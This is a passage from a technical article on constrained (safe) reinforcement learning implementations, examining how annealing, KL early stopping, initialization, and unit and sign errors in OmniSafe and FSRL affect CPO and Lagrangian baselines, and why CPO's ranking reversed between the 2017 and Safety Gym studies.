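In TRPO+, the counterpart to learning-rate annealing is shrinking the KL limit δ, which must fall faster than Adam's rate to have the same effect. TRPO's step length is proportional to √δ, so halving the step requires cutting δ to a quarter. To match a linear decay in Adam's rate, δ must equal δ₀(1 − k/K)² at iteration k of K. If δ fell linearly, steps at the halfway point could still be 71% of their initial length.

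OmniSafe's TRPO uses the same KL target throughout training, both to compute the step and to check it in the line search. If a researcher turns on learning-rate annealing for PPO-Lagrangian and compares it with OmniSafe's TRPO-Lagrangian, the annealing slows only PPO-Lagrangian's policy updates.

#### Evidence for annealing

Engstrom and colleagues found that PPO needed learning-rate annealing, among other details, to earn its highest rewards. Andrychowicz and colleagues found a smaller effect and consider annealing of secondary importance. In their tests, decaying the learning rate linearly to 0 raised scores on four of five tasks, but the gains were very small except on Ant, where scores rose by 15%.

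Different performance measures may explain part of this difference. Engstrom and colleagues measured rewards at the end of training, while Andrychowicz and colleagues averaged returns over the whole run. Annealing changes little at first, so averaging over the run dilutes any benefit that appears late. For safety papers that report final performance, the effect is probably closer to what Engstrom and colleagues found, though its size on constrained tasks is unknown.

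#### Dependence on the planned length

Because the formula contains K, two runs with identical settings but different planned lengths train differently from the first few iterations. After 5 million steps, the learning rate is half its initial value in a run planned for 10 million steps and zero in a run planned for 5 million. Cutting the longer run's learning curve at 5 million steps therefore does not show what the shorter run would have achieved. Continuing the shorter run doesn't help either, because its policy no longer changes.

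A comparison can go wrong when a paper quotes a baseline's result from an intermediate point of a longer run. By that point, the new method has finished annealing its learning rate and its updates are small and steady, while the baseline is still taking large steps that make its return and cost fluctuate.

#### When the policy slows down but λ does not

OmniSafe's annealing option applies only to the policy's learning rate. The critic's rate stays constant, and the multiplier has its own rate. A training script that one user posted on Hugging Face uses the same arrangement for a language model with reward and cost critics. It lowers the policy's rate along a cosine curve, keeps the critics' rate constant, and gives the multiplier λ a rate of 0.1 and a cap of 5.

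Suppose a program anneals the policy's rate linearly from 0.0003 and keeps λ's rate at the 0.035 in SafePO's documentation. The balance between them shifts throughout training:

| Training completed | Policy learning rate | Sum of the policy's remaining rates, as a share of the total | λ's rate relative to the policy's, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0003 | 100% | 1 times |
| 50% | 0.00015 | 25% | 2 times |
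| 90% | 0.00003 | 1% | 10 times |
| 99% | 0.000003 | 0.01% | 100 times |

The third column roughly measures how far the policy can still move. This distance falls with the square of the time left, because there are fewer updates and each one is smaller. If the agent is over its cost limit with 50 of 500 iterations (10%) left, λ can still rise by about 50 × 0.035 = 1.75, but the policy has only 1% of its total movement left.

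Annealing may therefore freeze the policy on whichever side of the cost limit it is on at the time. This is an inference, and it matters most when cost is still swinging above and below the limit late in training. Two seeds of the same baseline could then finish at costs of 18 and 32 because they were at different points in the cycle. The final λ would also be a poor estimate of the right penalty weight, since it would have kept changing after the policy stopped.

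Annealing can also steady a constrained agent, because smaller policy steps change the cost less from one iteration to the next. An agent that has settled near the limit is then more likely to stay there. Stooke and colleagues' finding that a faster multiplier shrank the cost swings may not carry over to annealing, even though both changes raise the ratio of the multiplier's learning rate to the policy's. Speeding up λ makes corrections faster, while annealing slows them by slowing the policy.

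Annealing the learning rate of the multiplier λ by the same proportion would keep the ratio between the two learning rates constant, but then neither the multiplier nor the policy could correct a late violation. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that updating the multiplier automatically is standard practice but that empirical evidence about it remains limited. It is probably safest to run a baseline with and without annealing and report both results, including the cost over the last several iterations rather than just the last.

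### Early stopping on KL divergence

OpenAI's *Source code for spinup.algos.pytorch.ppo.ppo*, the PPO program in Spinning Up, allows up to 80 gradient steps on each batch and estimates the KL divergence between the old and current policies before each step. If the estimate exceeds 1.5 times a target of 0.01, the policy's updates end for that iteration. The program keeps both learning rates constant during training and uses this early stopping in place of annealing, which would limit the policy over the whole run.

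Spinning Up's rule is looser than TRPO's limit. TRPO shrinks a step that goes too far, but Spinning Up keeps the step that crossed the threshold and only prevents the next one. Spinning Up also uses a noisy estimate of the KL divergence, the average of log π_old(a|s) − log π_new(a|s) over the actions in the batch. This average can be negative, although the true divergence cannot. The ICLR Blog Track post describes a lower-variance estimate, the average of (ρ − 1) − log ρ, where ρ is the probability ratio.

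Other programs apply the rule differently:

| Program | What it measures | When it checks | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning Up | Estimate from the whole batch | Before every gradient step | 1.5 × target |
| OmniSafe | KL divergence computed from the two action distributions | After each pass over the data | Target |
| FSRL | Average of the minibatch estimates during a pass | After each pass over the data | 1.5 × target |

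Checking the divergence only after each pass can detect a large policy change late. With 20,000 steps in a batch and minibatches of 64, the policy goes through about 313 gradient steps before the first check. FSRL's average also includes estimates from the start of the pass, when the policy had barely changed. If the divergence grew evenly from 0 to 0.06 during the first pass, the average would be 0.03. Training would continue because this equals FSRL's default threshold but does not exceed it.

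#### Does a limit on KL divergence help?

Clipping alone does not limit the KL divergence, so there is a reason to check it directly, but the evidence that doing so improves results is weak. Andrychowicz and colleagues did not test early stopping, but they added KL penalties and KL constraints to PPO and found no significant benefit except on HalfCheetah. Even there, the constraint's threshold made little difference, which suggests that the benefit came from the strong initial penalty rather than the limit itself. They suspect that PPO's loss already keeps the new policy close enough to the old one.

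However, their program started from well-tuned settings. Early stopping is more useful when the learning rate is too high for the task, as it may be when a researcher runs a baseline on a new task without tuning it.

#### Early stopping and the cost critic

In Spinning Up, early stopping affects only the policy, and the critic always takes 80 steps. In OmniSafe and FSRL, the same loop trains the policy and the critics, so stopping the policy also stops the critics. If the loop is set to make ten passes over a batch and stops after one, each critic gets a tenth of its usual training on that batch.

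In a constrained agent, this coupling gives the cost critic the least training when the policy and future costs are changing fastest, which happens when the agent has just discovered a new way to earn reward or when λ has risen sharply. This effect is inferred, and its size is unknown. A program that trains its critics in a separate loop, as Spinning Up does, avoids it. The standard TRPO-Lagrangian algorithm takes one policy step per batch and trains its critics separately, so a gap between it and PPO-Lagrangian could come partly from how well each program trains its cost critic.

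Early stopping can also cancel annealing for much of a run. Suppose that at the full learning rate the policy reaches the KL threshold after 20 of its 80 allowed steps. If successive steps point in about the same direction, it needs 40 steps at half the rate and 80 at a quarter of it. The policy then moves equally far in every iteration until training is three quarters complete, and annealing shortens its updates only after that. If a paper reports using both early stopping and annealing but doesn't report the measured KL divergence, readers can learn little about how fast the policy moved.

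### Initialization

Baselines uses orthogonal matrices as starting weights, meaning that their rows or columns are perpendicular to each other and equally long. A square orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every input, whereas an ordinary random matrix stretches some inputs and shrinks others. The ICLR Blog Track post gives the scales as √2 for hidden layers, 1 for the critic's output layer and 0.01 for the policy's output layer. All biases start at 0.

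Engstrom and colleagues used a single initialization setting to turn on both orthogonal weights and the layer scales. Andrychowicz and colleagues varied the two separately and found that the scale of the policy's last layer mattered far more than whether the weights were orthogonal. Making that layer's weights 100 times smaller improved performance on Humanoid by 66%. The scale of the critic's last layer mattered much less. Of the methods for drawing the other weights, only two did worse than the rest, both versions of He (or Kaiming) initialization.

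The class that builds OmniSafe's policy network uses `kaiming_uniform` by default and doesn't shrink the last layer. The last layer is the clearer difference, because OmniSafe's initial weights may not match the ones that did badly in the study. PyTorch's version of `kaiming_uniform` has a parameter that changes their scale.

#### What a small last layer does

For robots with continuous actions, the policy network outputs an average action, and the program adds random noise to it. If the last layer's weights start at their usual scale, this average varies arbitrarily with the observation. It might be 0.5 in one state and −0.4 in another, and training must first undo these random differences. If the weights start 100 times smaller, the averages become 0.005 and −0.004, so the robot initially behaves almost the same in every state and tries actions evenly on both sides of zero.

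FSRL starts with orthogonal weights and has an option to multiply the policy's last layer by 0.01. According to a code comment that cites Andrychowicz and colleagues' result, this option will help performance. It is off by default, so a baseline run with default settings does not get the benefit the comment describes.

#### Initial action noise

The amount of noise matters as well. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that performance was very sensitive to its initial standard deviation. A value of 0.5 worked best on every task except Hopper, where higher values did better. Most environments accept actions between −1 and 1, and programs commonly clip anything outside that range. If the average action is 0, the initial noise determines how often a sampled action falls outside it:

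| Initial standard deviation | Where it occurs | Sampled actions outside −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Baselines, OmniSafe | 32% |
| 0.61 | FSRL | 10% |
| 0.5 | Best value on four of five tasks in Andrychowicz and colleagues' study | 5% |

With a standard deviation of 1, nearly a third of the first commands to each motor are at full power in either direction. Passing actions through a tanh function instead of clipping them worked slightly better overall and improved performance on HalfCheetah by 30%. Andrychowicz and colleagues suspect this was mostly because tanh makes the initial actions smaller.

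Noise also affects how far one update can move the policy. For a single action with fixed noise σ, moving the average action by Δμ produces a KL divergence of Δμ²/(2σ²). A KL limit of 0.01 therefore allows the average to move by about 0.14 when σ is 1, by 0.09 when it is 0.61 and by 0.07 when it is 0.5. With the same KL limit, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO can thus correct unsafe behavior about twice as fast at σ = 1 as at σ = 0.5. The noisier policy may also need more correction, since random full-power actions can push a robot into a hazard.

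Programs usually let the noise change during training, and it tends to shrink as the policy improves. OmniSafe can also schedule the noise over the planned number of iterations, so the planned length of the run affects how the agent behaves at any given step, as it does with learning-rate annealing.

#### Why the starting policy matters more when violations count

In ordinary reinforcement learning, poor early performance matters only if it delays or prevents good final performance. A robot that falls over for its first 100,000 steps and then learns to run gets the same final score as one that never fell. But the cost rate used in safe reinforcement learning includes every unsafe step during training.

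Suppose two agents start at 100 and 40 unsafe steps per episode, and both improve at a steady pace to 25 after 50 iterations and stay there. During those iterations, the first agent averages 30 more unsafe steps per episode than the second. With 30 episodes per iteration, it takes 45,000 more unsafe steps in total, which raises its cost rate over 10 million steps by 0.0045. This is 18% of the 0.025 cost rate that corresponds to the limit, even though the two final policies could be identical.

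The effect of initialization on cost early in training depends on the task, and the effects described here are inferred. In Safety Gym, a policy initialized with a random bias toward certain actions may drive the robot steadily in one direction and across several hazards. A policy whose average action is near zero mostly makes the robot jitter in place, because its random commands tend to cancel out. The second policy should usually incur less cost, unless the robot starts inside a hazard and fails to leave.

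However, a cautious start may only postpone violations. While the robot barely moves, its cost stays below the limit and λ stays near 0. The robot then learns to drive toward goals with almost no penalty on cost, and λ starts to rise only after the cost exceeds the limit. An agent that enters hazards from the beginning provides data for updating λ and training the cost critic earlier. The benefit of a small last layer therefore depends partly on the multiplier's starting value. CPO has no such starting value, but if the starting policy's cost is far above the limit, its first steps can only reduce cost.

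Readers can check published learning curves for a mismatch in initialization. The first batch of data comes from the starting policy, so two methods with the same initialization should have about the same average return and cost at the first point. If a new method already has a much lower cost than PPO-Lagrangian there, its update rule cannot be the reason. The difference could come from initialization, from chance if there are few seeds, or from a safety mechanism that overrides actions from the first step.

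#### Activations and network width

Andrychowicz and colleagues found that tanh activations performed best and ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0, performed worst. OmniSafe's policy class uses ReLU by default, but the library's documentation for PPO-Lagrangian lists tanh and two hidden layers of 64 units. Someone who builds a policy from the class without the library's configuration could therefore get a weaker network than the documented baseline.

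The best policy width depended on the task, and a policy that was too narrow or too wide could perform much worse. Wider critics had no apparent disadvantage. On HalfCheetah, the best results came from a policy with 16 to 32 units per layer and a critic with 256. SafePO uses 64 units for most robots and 256 for the four-legged Doggo and Ant, while FSRL uses 128 by default. If these findings also hold for cost critics, a researcher who has to choose one width for all networks has more reason to worry about making the cost critic too narrow than too wide.

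Separate networks for the policy and the critic also performed better on four of the five tasks. The ICLR Blog Track post also found that separate networks did better in its own tests on simple control problems, and attributes this to competition between the policy and critic objectives in a shared network. A constrained program that shares layers among the policy, the reward critic and the cost critic trains the same weights on three objectives. When costs are rare, the cost critic's errors are small most of the time, so it may have the least influence on what the shared layers learn.

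## CPO, the units of cost and a ranking that reversed

Lagrangian methods can compensate for a wrongly scaled cost signal over time by adjusting λ, but CPO has no learned multiplier. It uses the current excess cost and the cost gradient to calculate how far to move the policy. If a program puts those two quantities in different units, every step calculated this way is the wrong size. CPO beat a Lagrangian baseline in the paper that introduced it, but lost to two Lagrangian baselines on Safety Gym two years later. Differences in code are one possible reason for the reversal.

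### How CPO chooses a step

Let x be the change in the policy's parameters. A batch of experience supplies the reward gradient g, the cost gradient b, and the excess cost c = Ĵ_C − d, which is negative when the policy is below its limit. With F as the matrix that measures KL divergence, Achiam and colleagues solve

$$\max_x\; g\cdot x\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b\cdot x\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12 x^\top F x\le\delta$$

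The quantity c + b·x is the excess cost that the linear approximation predicts after the step. To solve the problem, attach a price ν to the cost constraint and a price κ to the KL limit, then set the derivative of g·x − ν(c + b·x) − κ(½xᵀFx − δ) to zero:

$$x=\frac1\kappa F^{-1}(g-\nu b)$$

This has the same form as a TRPO-Lagrangian step, with ν in place of λ. Write q = gᵀF⁻¹g, r = gᵀF⁻¹b and s = bᵀF⁻¹b. When the best step lies on both limits, substituting x into them gives

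$$\nu=\frac{r+\kappa c}{s},\qquad \kappa=\sqrt{\frac{q-r^2/s}{2\delta-c^2/s}}$$

The sign of the denominator 2δ − c²/s shows whether the cost limit cuts through the trust region. A step inside the region can change the predicted cost by at most √(2δs), so if c is larger than that, no such step can bring the policy back to its limit.

A small example covers the possible cases. Suppose the policy has two parameters, F is the identity matrix and δ is 0.5, so a step has length at most 1. Let g = (3, 4) and b = (2, 0). Only the first parameter affects cost, and one step can change the cost by at most 2.

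| Excess cost c | Situation | CPO's step | Predicted excess afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | No step in the trust region reaches the limit | (0.60, 0.80), the plain TRPO step | −2.8 |
| −0.4 | The TRPO step would break the limit | (0.20, 0.98) | 0 |
| 1 | The policy is over the limit but can return in one step | (−0.50, 0.87) | 0 |
| 3 | No step in the trust region reaches the limit | (−1, 0), the recovery step | 1 |

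The recovery step in the last row ignores reward and lowers cost as fast as the trust region allows:

$$x=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{s}}\;F^{-1}b$$

CPO's guarantee is weaker than its reputation. Achiam and colleagues proved that if the problem these formulas approximate is solved exactly, the next policy's discounted cost is at most d + √(2δ)γε/(1−γ)². Here ε is the largest magnitude, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. With their settings of γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 5,600ε. An agent that is unsafe at every step has a discounted cost of 200, so with a limit of d = 10, the bound rules out nothing once ε exceeds 0.034. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that stays strictly within the limit, but its steps would be too small to be practical.

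### Approximations in the code

The formulas need exact values of g, b, c and F, but a program has only estimates. OmniSafe's *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, which documents a simpler successor to CPO, lists three sources of error: sampling, the linear and quadratic approximations, and conjugate gradients. Programmers' choices also affect the size of these errors.

A CPO implementation runs conjugate gradients twice, to estimate F⁻¹g and F⁻¹b. In TRPO, an inaccurate estimate makes the step direction worse, but the line search can still shorten a step that is too long. In CPO, an inaccurate estimate also changes r and s, and these determine which row of the table applies and how much cost the step removes.

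Programs usually keep the calculation stable by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to F, which is called damping. FSRL adds 0.1 by default. If F has a curvature of 0.01 in some direction, damping raises it to 0.11, and that direction then contributes 11 times less to s. If b points mainly that way, the cost change that seems reachable in one step shrinks by a factor of 3.3. The program may then take a recovery step, which ignores reward, even though an ordinary step would have met the limit.

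OmniSafe's CPO code (2023) also saves time by estimating F from only every nth observation, where n is a setting, but computes the gradients from the whole batch. The smaller sample for F adds noise to r and s.

The line search also differs between programs. Achiam and colleagues' algorithm searches for a step that satisfies the estimated cost constraint. When the policy is over its limit, OmniSafe and FSRL require only that the estimated cost not rise. In the third row of the table, a step cut to 80% of its length would remove 0.8 of the excess instead of 1, and both programs could accept it. OmniSafe's CPO documentation shows a line search that accepts a KL divergence of up to 1.5 times the target, but the code rejects any step above the target.

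OmniSafe tries up to 20 step lengths, each 80% of the one before, and keeps the old policy if none passes. FSRL first rescales the whole step to a length of 1 in parameter space, which discards the length CPO solved for. It then tries ten lengths, down to 0.13. If all ten fail, it leaves the policy at the last one, even if the KL divergence there is above the limit.

### Why the units must match

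Suppose a policy has a single parameter, its cost is 5 above the limit, and raising the parameter by 1 raises the cost by 2. Then c = 5 and b = 2, and the step x must satisfy 5 + 2x ≤ 0, so x can be at most −2.5. If reward increases with the parameter and the trust region is wide enough, CPO takes a step of exactly −2.5, which removes the whole excess.

Suppose the program divides the cost advantages by their standard deviation of 0.1. It computes b from those advantages, so b becomes 20, but it computes c from measured episode costs, so c is still 5. The constraint is now 5 + 20x ≤ 0, and CPO takes a step of −0.25, which reduces the excess by 0.5 instead of 5. The next update starts from 4.5 and removes 0.45. Because each update removes only 10% of the remaining excess, the program needs 22 updates to bring it below 0.5, whereas a program with matching units removes all of it in one.

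Below the limit, the same mistake makes CPO too cautious. With c = −5, the program allows the parameter to rise by only 0.25 when it could safely rise by 2.5.

Dividing c by 0.1 as well would solve the problem, since 50 + 20x ≤ 0 again gives x ≤ −2.5. Centering the cost advantages is harmless because it leaves b unchanged on average. Rescaling the reward is also harmless, because if g becomes ten times larger, so do κ and ν, and x stays the same. Normalizing the reward advantages therefore has no effect on CPO's step, although it changes the weight of cost relative to reward in some Lagrangian programs.

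Achiam and colleagues encountered an oversized b in their own experiments. On the more complex robots, setting λ_GAE to 1 for costs led to "substantial overestimates of the constraint gradient magnitude" and then to unsafe steps. An oversized b has the same effect whether it comes from noisy advantage estimates or from a division by 0.1. They fixed the problem by lowering λ_GAE to 0.5 for costs while keeping it at 0.95 for rewards. A value of 0.92 for costs worked nearly as well, so using the reward setting for both would have made little difference, but using 1 for costs would have made the baseline much less safe.

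A program must also account for episode length before it compares c and b. The excess c is measured in unsafe steps per episode, while programs usually compute b as an average over single steps. In a 1,000-step episode, lowering the average cost per step by 0.005 lowers the episode's total by 5, so the program must divide c by 1,000 or multiply b by 1,000.

### Units and signs in OmniSafe and FSRL

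OmniSafe centers its cost advantages but doesn't rescale them, which suits CPO. However, its CPO code sets c to the average episode cost minus the limit without dividing by the episode length, so for 1,000-step episodes c is 1,000 times too large compared with b.

s is at most about σ_c², where σ_c is the standard deviation of the cost advantages. With δ = 0.01 and σ_c = 1, one policy update can therefore change the average cost by at most about 0.14 per environment step, or about 140 per episode. A policy whose episode cost exceeds the limit by 5 could often return to the limit in one update. However, OmniSafe's code compares the per-episode excess of 5 directly with the per-step 0.14, so it treats the limit as out of reach.

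The two middle rows of the table, in which CPO weighs reward against cost, then apply only when the average cost is within about 0.14 unsafe steps of the limit. Otherwise, the program takes a plain TRPO update below the limit and a recovery update above it. The line search doesn't correct this, because when the average cost is 5 unsafe steps below the limit, it allows the average cost per step to rise by 5, far more than any update could cause. The program can still keep the average cost near the limit by alternating between the two kinds of update, but this is not the method the CPO paper describes.

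FSRL also leaves c in episode units, and by default it divides the cost advantages by their standard deviation, σ_c. The two errors partly cancel. Leaving c in episode units makes b 1,000 times too small, and if σ_c is 0.1, the division makes b 10 times larger, so it ends up 100 times too small. FSRL therefore behaves like a switch as well.

OmniSafe's code appears to contain a sign error too. Achiam and colleagues maximize g·x in their main text but minimize it in the appendix, where they give the closed-form solution. This reverses the sign of r, so the numerator of ν is κc + r in the main text and κc − r in the appendix. OmniSafe uses the appendix's formula with the main text's gradient. FSRL uses the same formula but also reverses the sign of b, which makes it correct.

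In the table's second row, where c is −0.4, the wrong sign gives ν = 0 instead of 1.09, so the program proposes the plain TRPO step. The line search shrinks this step to about a third of its length to keep the cost within the limit. The shortened step gains 1.6 units of predicted reward, while the correct one gains 4.5. In the third row, where c is 1, the program proposes the TRPO step again. Every shortened version raises the cost, so the line search rejects them all and the policy does not move.

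This error rarely matters while c is in episode units, because the code hardly ever reaches the formula for ν. If a programmer corrected only the units, the error would matter, because an agent slightly over its limit could then get stuck above it.

### The 2017 comparison

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on Circle, the circular running task described earlier, and on Gather, in which a robot receives a reward of 10 for each green apple and a cost of 1 for each red bomb. They tested a point robot and a four-legged ant on both tasks, and a simple humanoid only on Circle.

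The main baseline, primal-dual optimization (PDO), was essentially TRPO-Lagrangian. Achiam and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.001 and 0.01 for the multiplier and reported results for 0.01, which worked better. All algorithms shared the other settings, including the λ_GAE for costs.

CPO brought the cost to the limit quickly and kept it there, while PDO often overcorrected or undercorrected. On the ant's Circle task, PDO roughly met the limit until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. CPO controlled the cost better without losing reward. The paper presents these results as learning curves, averaged over five seeds for the point robot and ten for the others.

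On every task except the point robot's Gather, CPO also had a failure predictor, a small network that estimated the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. The program added this probability to the cost at each step, with a weight of 1 on the Circle tasks and 0.01 on the ant's Gather task, and applied the limit to the sum. This creates a safety margin. With a weight of 1, an agent that has 10 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode and an average predicted probability of 0.01 has a total cost of 20, so a limit of 20 allows it only 10 unsafe steps.

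The learning curves for those tasks also show this padded cost rather than the number of unsafe steps. In a separate test that measured the actual cost, the predictor generally helped CPO keep to the limit, but CPO came close to the limit without it.

### The Safety Gym comparison

Ray and colleagues tested CPO on 18 tasks. Three robots (a point robot, a two-wheeled car and the four-legged Doggo) each had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box, with a few or many unsafe objects nearby. Depending on the task, the robots had to avoid hazards, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving obstacles. Every episode had a new random layout, so a robot could not memorize a safe route.

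To average over tasks, Ray and colleagues divided each result by that of PPO without any constraint:

$$\text{normalized return}=\frac{J_R}{J_R^{\mathrm{PPO}}},\qquad \text{normalized violation}=\frac{\max(0,\,J_C-d)}{J_C^{\mathrm{PPO}}-d}$$

If PPO has 75 unsafe steps per episode and the limit is 25, an agent with 55 has a violation of 0.6. The cost rate, which covers the whole of training, is also relative to PPO's. The averages over all 18 tasks were as follows:

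| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

CPO earned more than twice the return of TRPO-Lagrangian but stayed far over the cost limit. Under Ray and colleagues' rule that any agent over the limit ranks below every agent within it, both Lagrangian methods beat CPO. The Lagrangian methods' small violations may be noise. The formula counts only runs above the limit, so an agent that fluctuates around the limit gets a positive score even if its average cost equals the limit.

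With three seeds per task, each row averages 54 runs. The table has no error bars, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference in violation, which was large for all three robots:

| Robot | TRPO violation | CPO violation | TRPO-Lagrangian violation | CPO return | TRPO-Lagrangian return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.975 | 0.353 | 0.014 | 1.005 | 0.565 |
| Car | 0.909 | 0.361 | 0.022 | 0.794 | 0.374 |
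| Doggo | 1.513 | 1.065 | 0.019 | 0.552 | 0.054 |

Doggo accounts for 60% of CPO's average violation. On the Doggo tasks, CPO exceeded the limit by more than unconstrained PPO did, but by less than unconstrained TRPO. TRPO-Lagrangian kept Doggo safe mainly by preventing it from accomplishing much, with a return of 0.054. On the point robot's tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit and still earned more than half of PPO's return, so a constrained agent could make progress there.

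TRPO-Lagrangian earned more than PPO-Lagrangian on the point robot's tasks, 0.565 to 0.348. Plain TRPO already led plain PPO on those tasks, 1.436 to 1.0, so much of the gap probably came from the underlying programs rather than from how the two Lagrangian methods handled cost.

### Explaining the reversal

The Safety Gym paper acknowledges that its result contradicts the earlier one. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors and infer that their tasks are harder than those in earlier tests of CPO. Achiam was an author of both papers, so unfamiliarity with CPO is unlikely to explain the result.

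Approximation errors affect CPO and Lagrangian methods differently. If every update raises the cost by 5 more than CPO predicts, an update meant to bring the cost to the limit leaves it 5 above. The next update is meant to remove that excess, but the same error adds it back. If an oversized b also causes each update to remove only a tenth of the excess, the excess settles at 50, where the 5 removed balance the 5 added. A Lagrangian method with the same errors would keep raising λ as long as the cost stayed above the limit. This would explain why TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit although it uses the same conjugate gradients and trust region.

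The results by robot fit this explanation, since CPO did worst on Doggo, the hardest robot to control. The results by difficulty are less clear. CPO's normalized violation was 0.757 on tasks with few unsafe objects and 0.428 on those with many, but PPO's own excess was larger on the crowded tasks, so CPO's smaller ratio there could still mean more unsafe steps.

The two studies also differed in much more than the difficulty of their tasks:

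| | Achiam and colleagues | Ray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Failure predictor | On four of five tasks | None |
| Cost in the reported results | Padded by the predictor on four of five tasks | Actual unsafe steps |
| Full-length episodes per batch | 50 to about 3,300 | 30, or 60 for Doggo |
| Hidden layers of the policy | 64 and 32 units | 256 and 256 units |
| Cost limit | 0.1 to 10 | 25 |
| Seeds per task | 5 or 10 | 3 |

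The most obvious change to the algorithm is the missing failure predictor. Without it, CPO aimed at the limit with no margin for error. The 2017 test suggests that this matters only a little, but CPO's errors were already small on the tasks it used. On Safety Gym, the predictor might have helped more, or it might have been too inaccurate to help.

Smaller batches make c less reliable. If episode cost has a standard deviation of 30, its average over 30 episodes has a standard error of 5.5, compared with 2.1 over the 200 episodes in each of the ant's batches. CPO treats each average as exact, while λ smooths the noise over many updates. But this noise is as likely to make c too low as too high, so it would explain an unsteady cost better than one that stays far above the limit.

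A mismatch in units is also possible, because the Safety Gym paper does not describe how its CPO program scales cost advantages or converts c. The results make an oversized c, as in OmniSafe and FSRL, unlikely, because the program would then take recovery steps whenever the cost was over the limit, and the cost should not have stayed so high. An oversized b would fit the results better, but so would the approximation errors that Ray and colleagues proposed, and final scores are not enough to distinguish between the two.

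Later work has not settled the matter. *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) still lists better constraint enforcement than primal-dual methods among CPO's main advantages, whereas OmniSafe's documentation calls CPO "slightly inferior in performance." *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on CPO's trust-region step. *KFCPO* (2025) replaces the iterative approximation of F with one computed directly for each layer, but this change addresses only one of the possible errors.

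Running the Safety Gym code on the 2017 tasks would better distinguish between the explanations. If CPO stayed within the cost limit without a failure predictor, the reversal would likely be due to Safety Gym's harder tasks. If it did not, the code or its settings would probably be the cause. Comparing the predicted and measured changes in cost after each update would then show whether b was too large. OmniSafe and FSRL already log most of the data needed for this comparison, including r, s, ν and which case of the solution each update used.

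## The same algorithm name in different libraries

OmniSafe and FSRL both implement CPO from Achiam and colleagues' paper, but they can compute different steps from the same batch of data. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian also vary between libraries. A results table usually lists only the algorithm's name, so readers also need to know the library and which settings were on to tell what a baseline did.

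### What the names cover

Implementations that share a name differ most in how they update the Lagrange multiplier λ. FSRL's documentation defines PPOLagrangian and TRPOLagrangian as PPO and TRPO with a PID Lagrangian. This rule, from Stooke and colleagues, adjusts λ in response to the current violation, rising cost and accumulated violations. SafePO and OmniSafe use the name PPO-Lagrangian (PPO-Lag or PPOLag) for the plain rule, which responds only to accumulated violations, and list the PID version separately as CPPO-PID or CPPOPID.

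The two rules produce very different multipliers at the libraries' default settings. Suppose the first measured cost is 60 and the limit is 25. SafePO's plain rule starts λ at 0.001 and moves it by about 0.035 per update, so λ is 0.036 after the first update. FSRL's default constants are 0.05 for the current violation, 0.0005 for the accumulated violation and 0.1 for a rise in cost. The first two terms alone give a λ of 0.05 × 35 + 0.0005 × 35, or about 1.77. SafePO would need about 50 updates to reach that value, which is a million steps of experience at its batch size of 20,000.

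The PID rule also lowers λ sooner when the cost falls. If the cost then drops to exactly 25, FSRL's λ falls to its small integral term, 0.0175, while SafePO's λ keeps rising for a while because of Adam's momentum, reaching about 0.06 at the next update. Under FSRL's rule, an agent that needs a steady penalty to stay at the limit will therefore drift back above it. If the agent needs λ = 1 and adjusts to each new λ at once, FSRL's constants would first let its cost settle about 20 above the limit. The excess would then shrink by 1% per update, taking about 300 updates to fall below 1. With SafePO's constants for CPPO-PID (0.1, 0.01 and 0.01), the excess would start at about 9 and fall below 1 after about 24 updates. Two implementations of "PID Lagrangian" can therefore behave very differently if their constants differ.

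*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced SafePO along with an updated version of the Safety Gym tasks, and its results show that the choice of rule matters even within one library. On CarGoal1, in which the car robot drives to goals among hazards, the plain rule reached 43% of unconstrained PPO's return at 0.39 times the cost limit, while the PID rule reached 3% at 2.47 times the limit. On the Hopper velocity task, the PID rule did better, reaching 73% of PPO's return at about half the cost of the plain rule, which reached 58%. Across the 26 single-agent tasks with normalized scores, the plain rule finished within the limit on 19 and the PID rule on 15. Ji and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the PID rule is safer, because its cost swung less during training. Neither version is clearly stronger, but swapping one for the other could change a reported baseline substantially.

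In the same results, some constrained algorithms earned much higher returns than unconstrained PPO, which is a reason to be careful with scores divided by PPO's return. On PointCircle1, PPO earned 54.6 and its plain Lagrangian version 47.0, but the PID version earned 93.8, TRPO-Lagrangian 90.9 and CPO 92.1. The car robot's Circle tasks show the same split. A cost limit only rules policies out, so it can't raise the best possible return. Either PPO got stuck at a poor policy or the two groups of runs differed in something besides the algorithm, such as the version of the task.

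CPO has its own variants, as the previous section showed, both between the two papers that tested it and between OmniSafe's and FSRL's programs.

The same task name can also refer to different environments. Safety-Gymnasium kept the names of many Safety Gym tasks, but Ji and colleagues replaced the interface to the physics engine and adjusted the point and car robots to stop them from oscillating too much. PointGoal1 scores from Safety Gym in 2019 and Safety-Gymnasium in 2023 therefore come from different robots.

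### The defaults side by side

The table compares PPO-Lagrangian in four libraries. The entries for safety-starter-agents, the code behind the Safety Gym baselines, come from the paper by Ray and colleagues and SourcePulse's summary of the code. The SafePO entries come from Ji and colleagues and SafePO's documentation. "Not listed" means these sources do not list the setting, and "configurable" means the value depends on the library's configuration.

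| | safety-starter-agents | SafePO | OmniSafe | FSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation scaling | None | On | Configurable | No option in the policy class |
| Reward scaling | None | Not in the printed setup | Configurable | Off |
| Value clipping | None | Not listed | None | Off |
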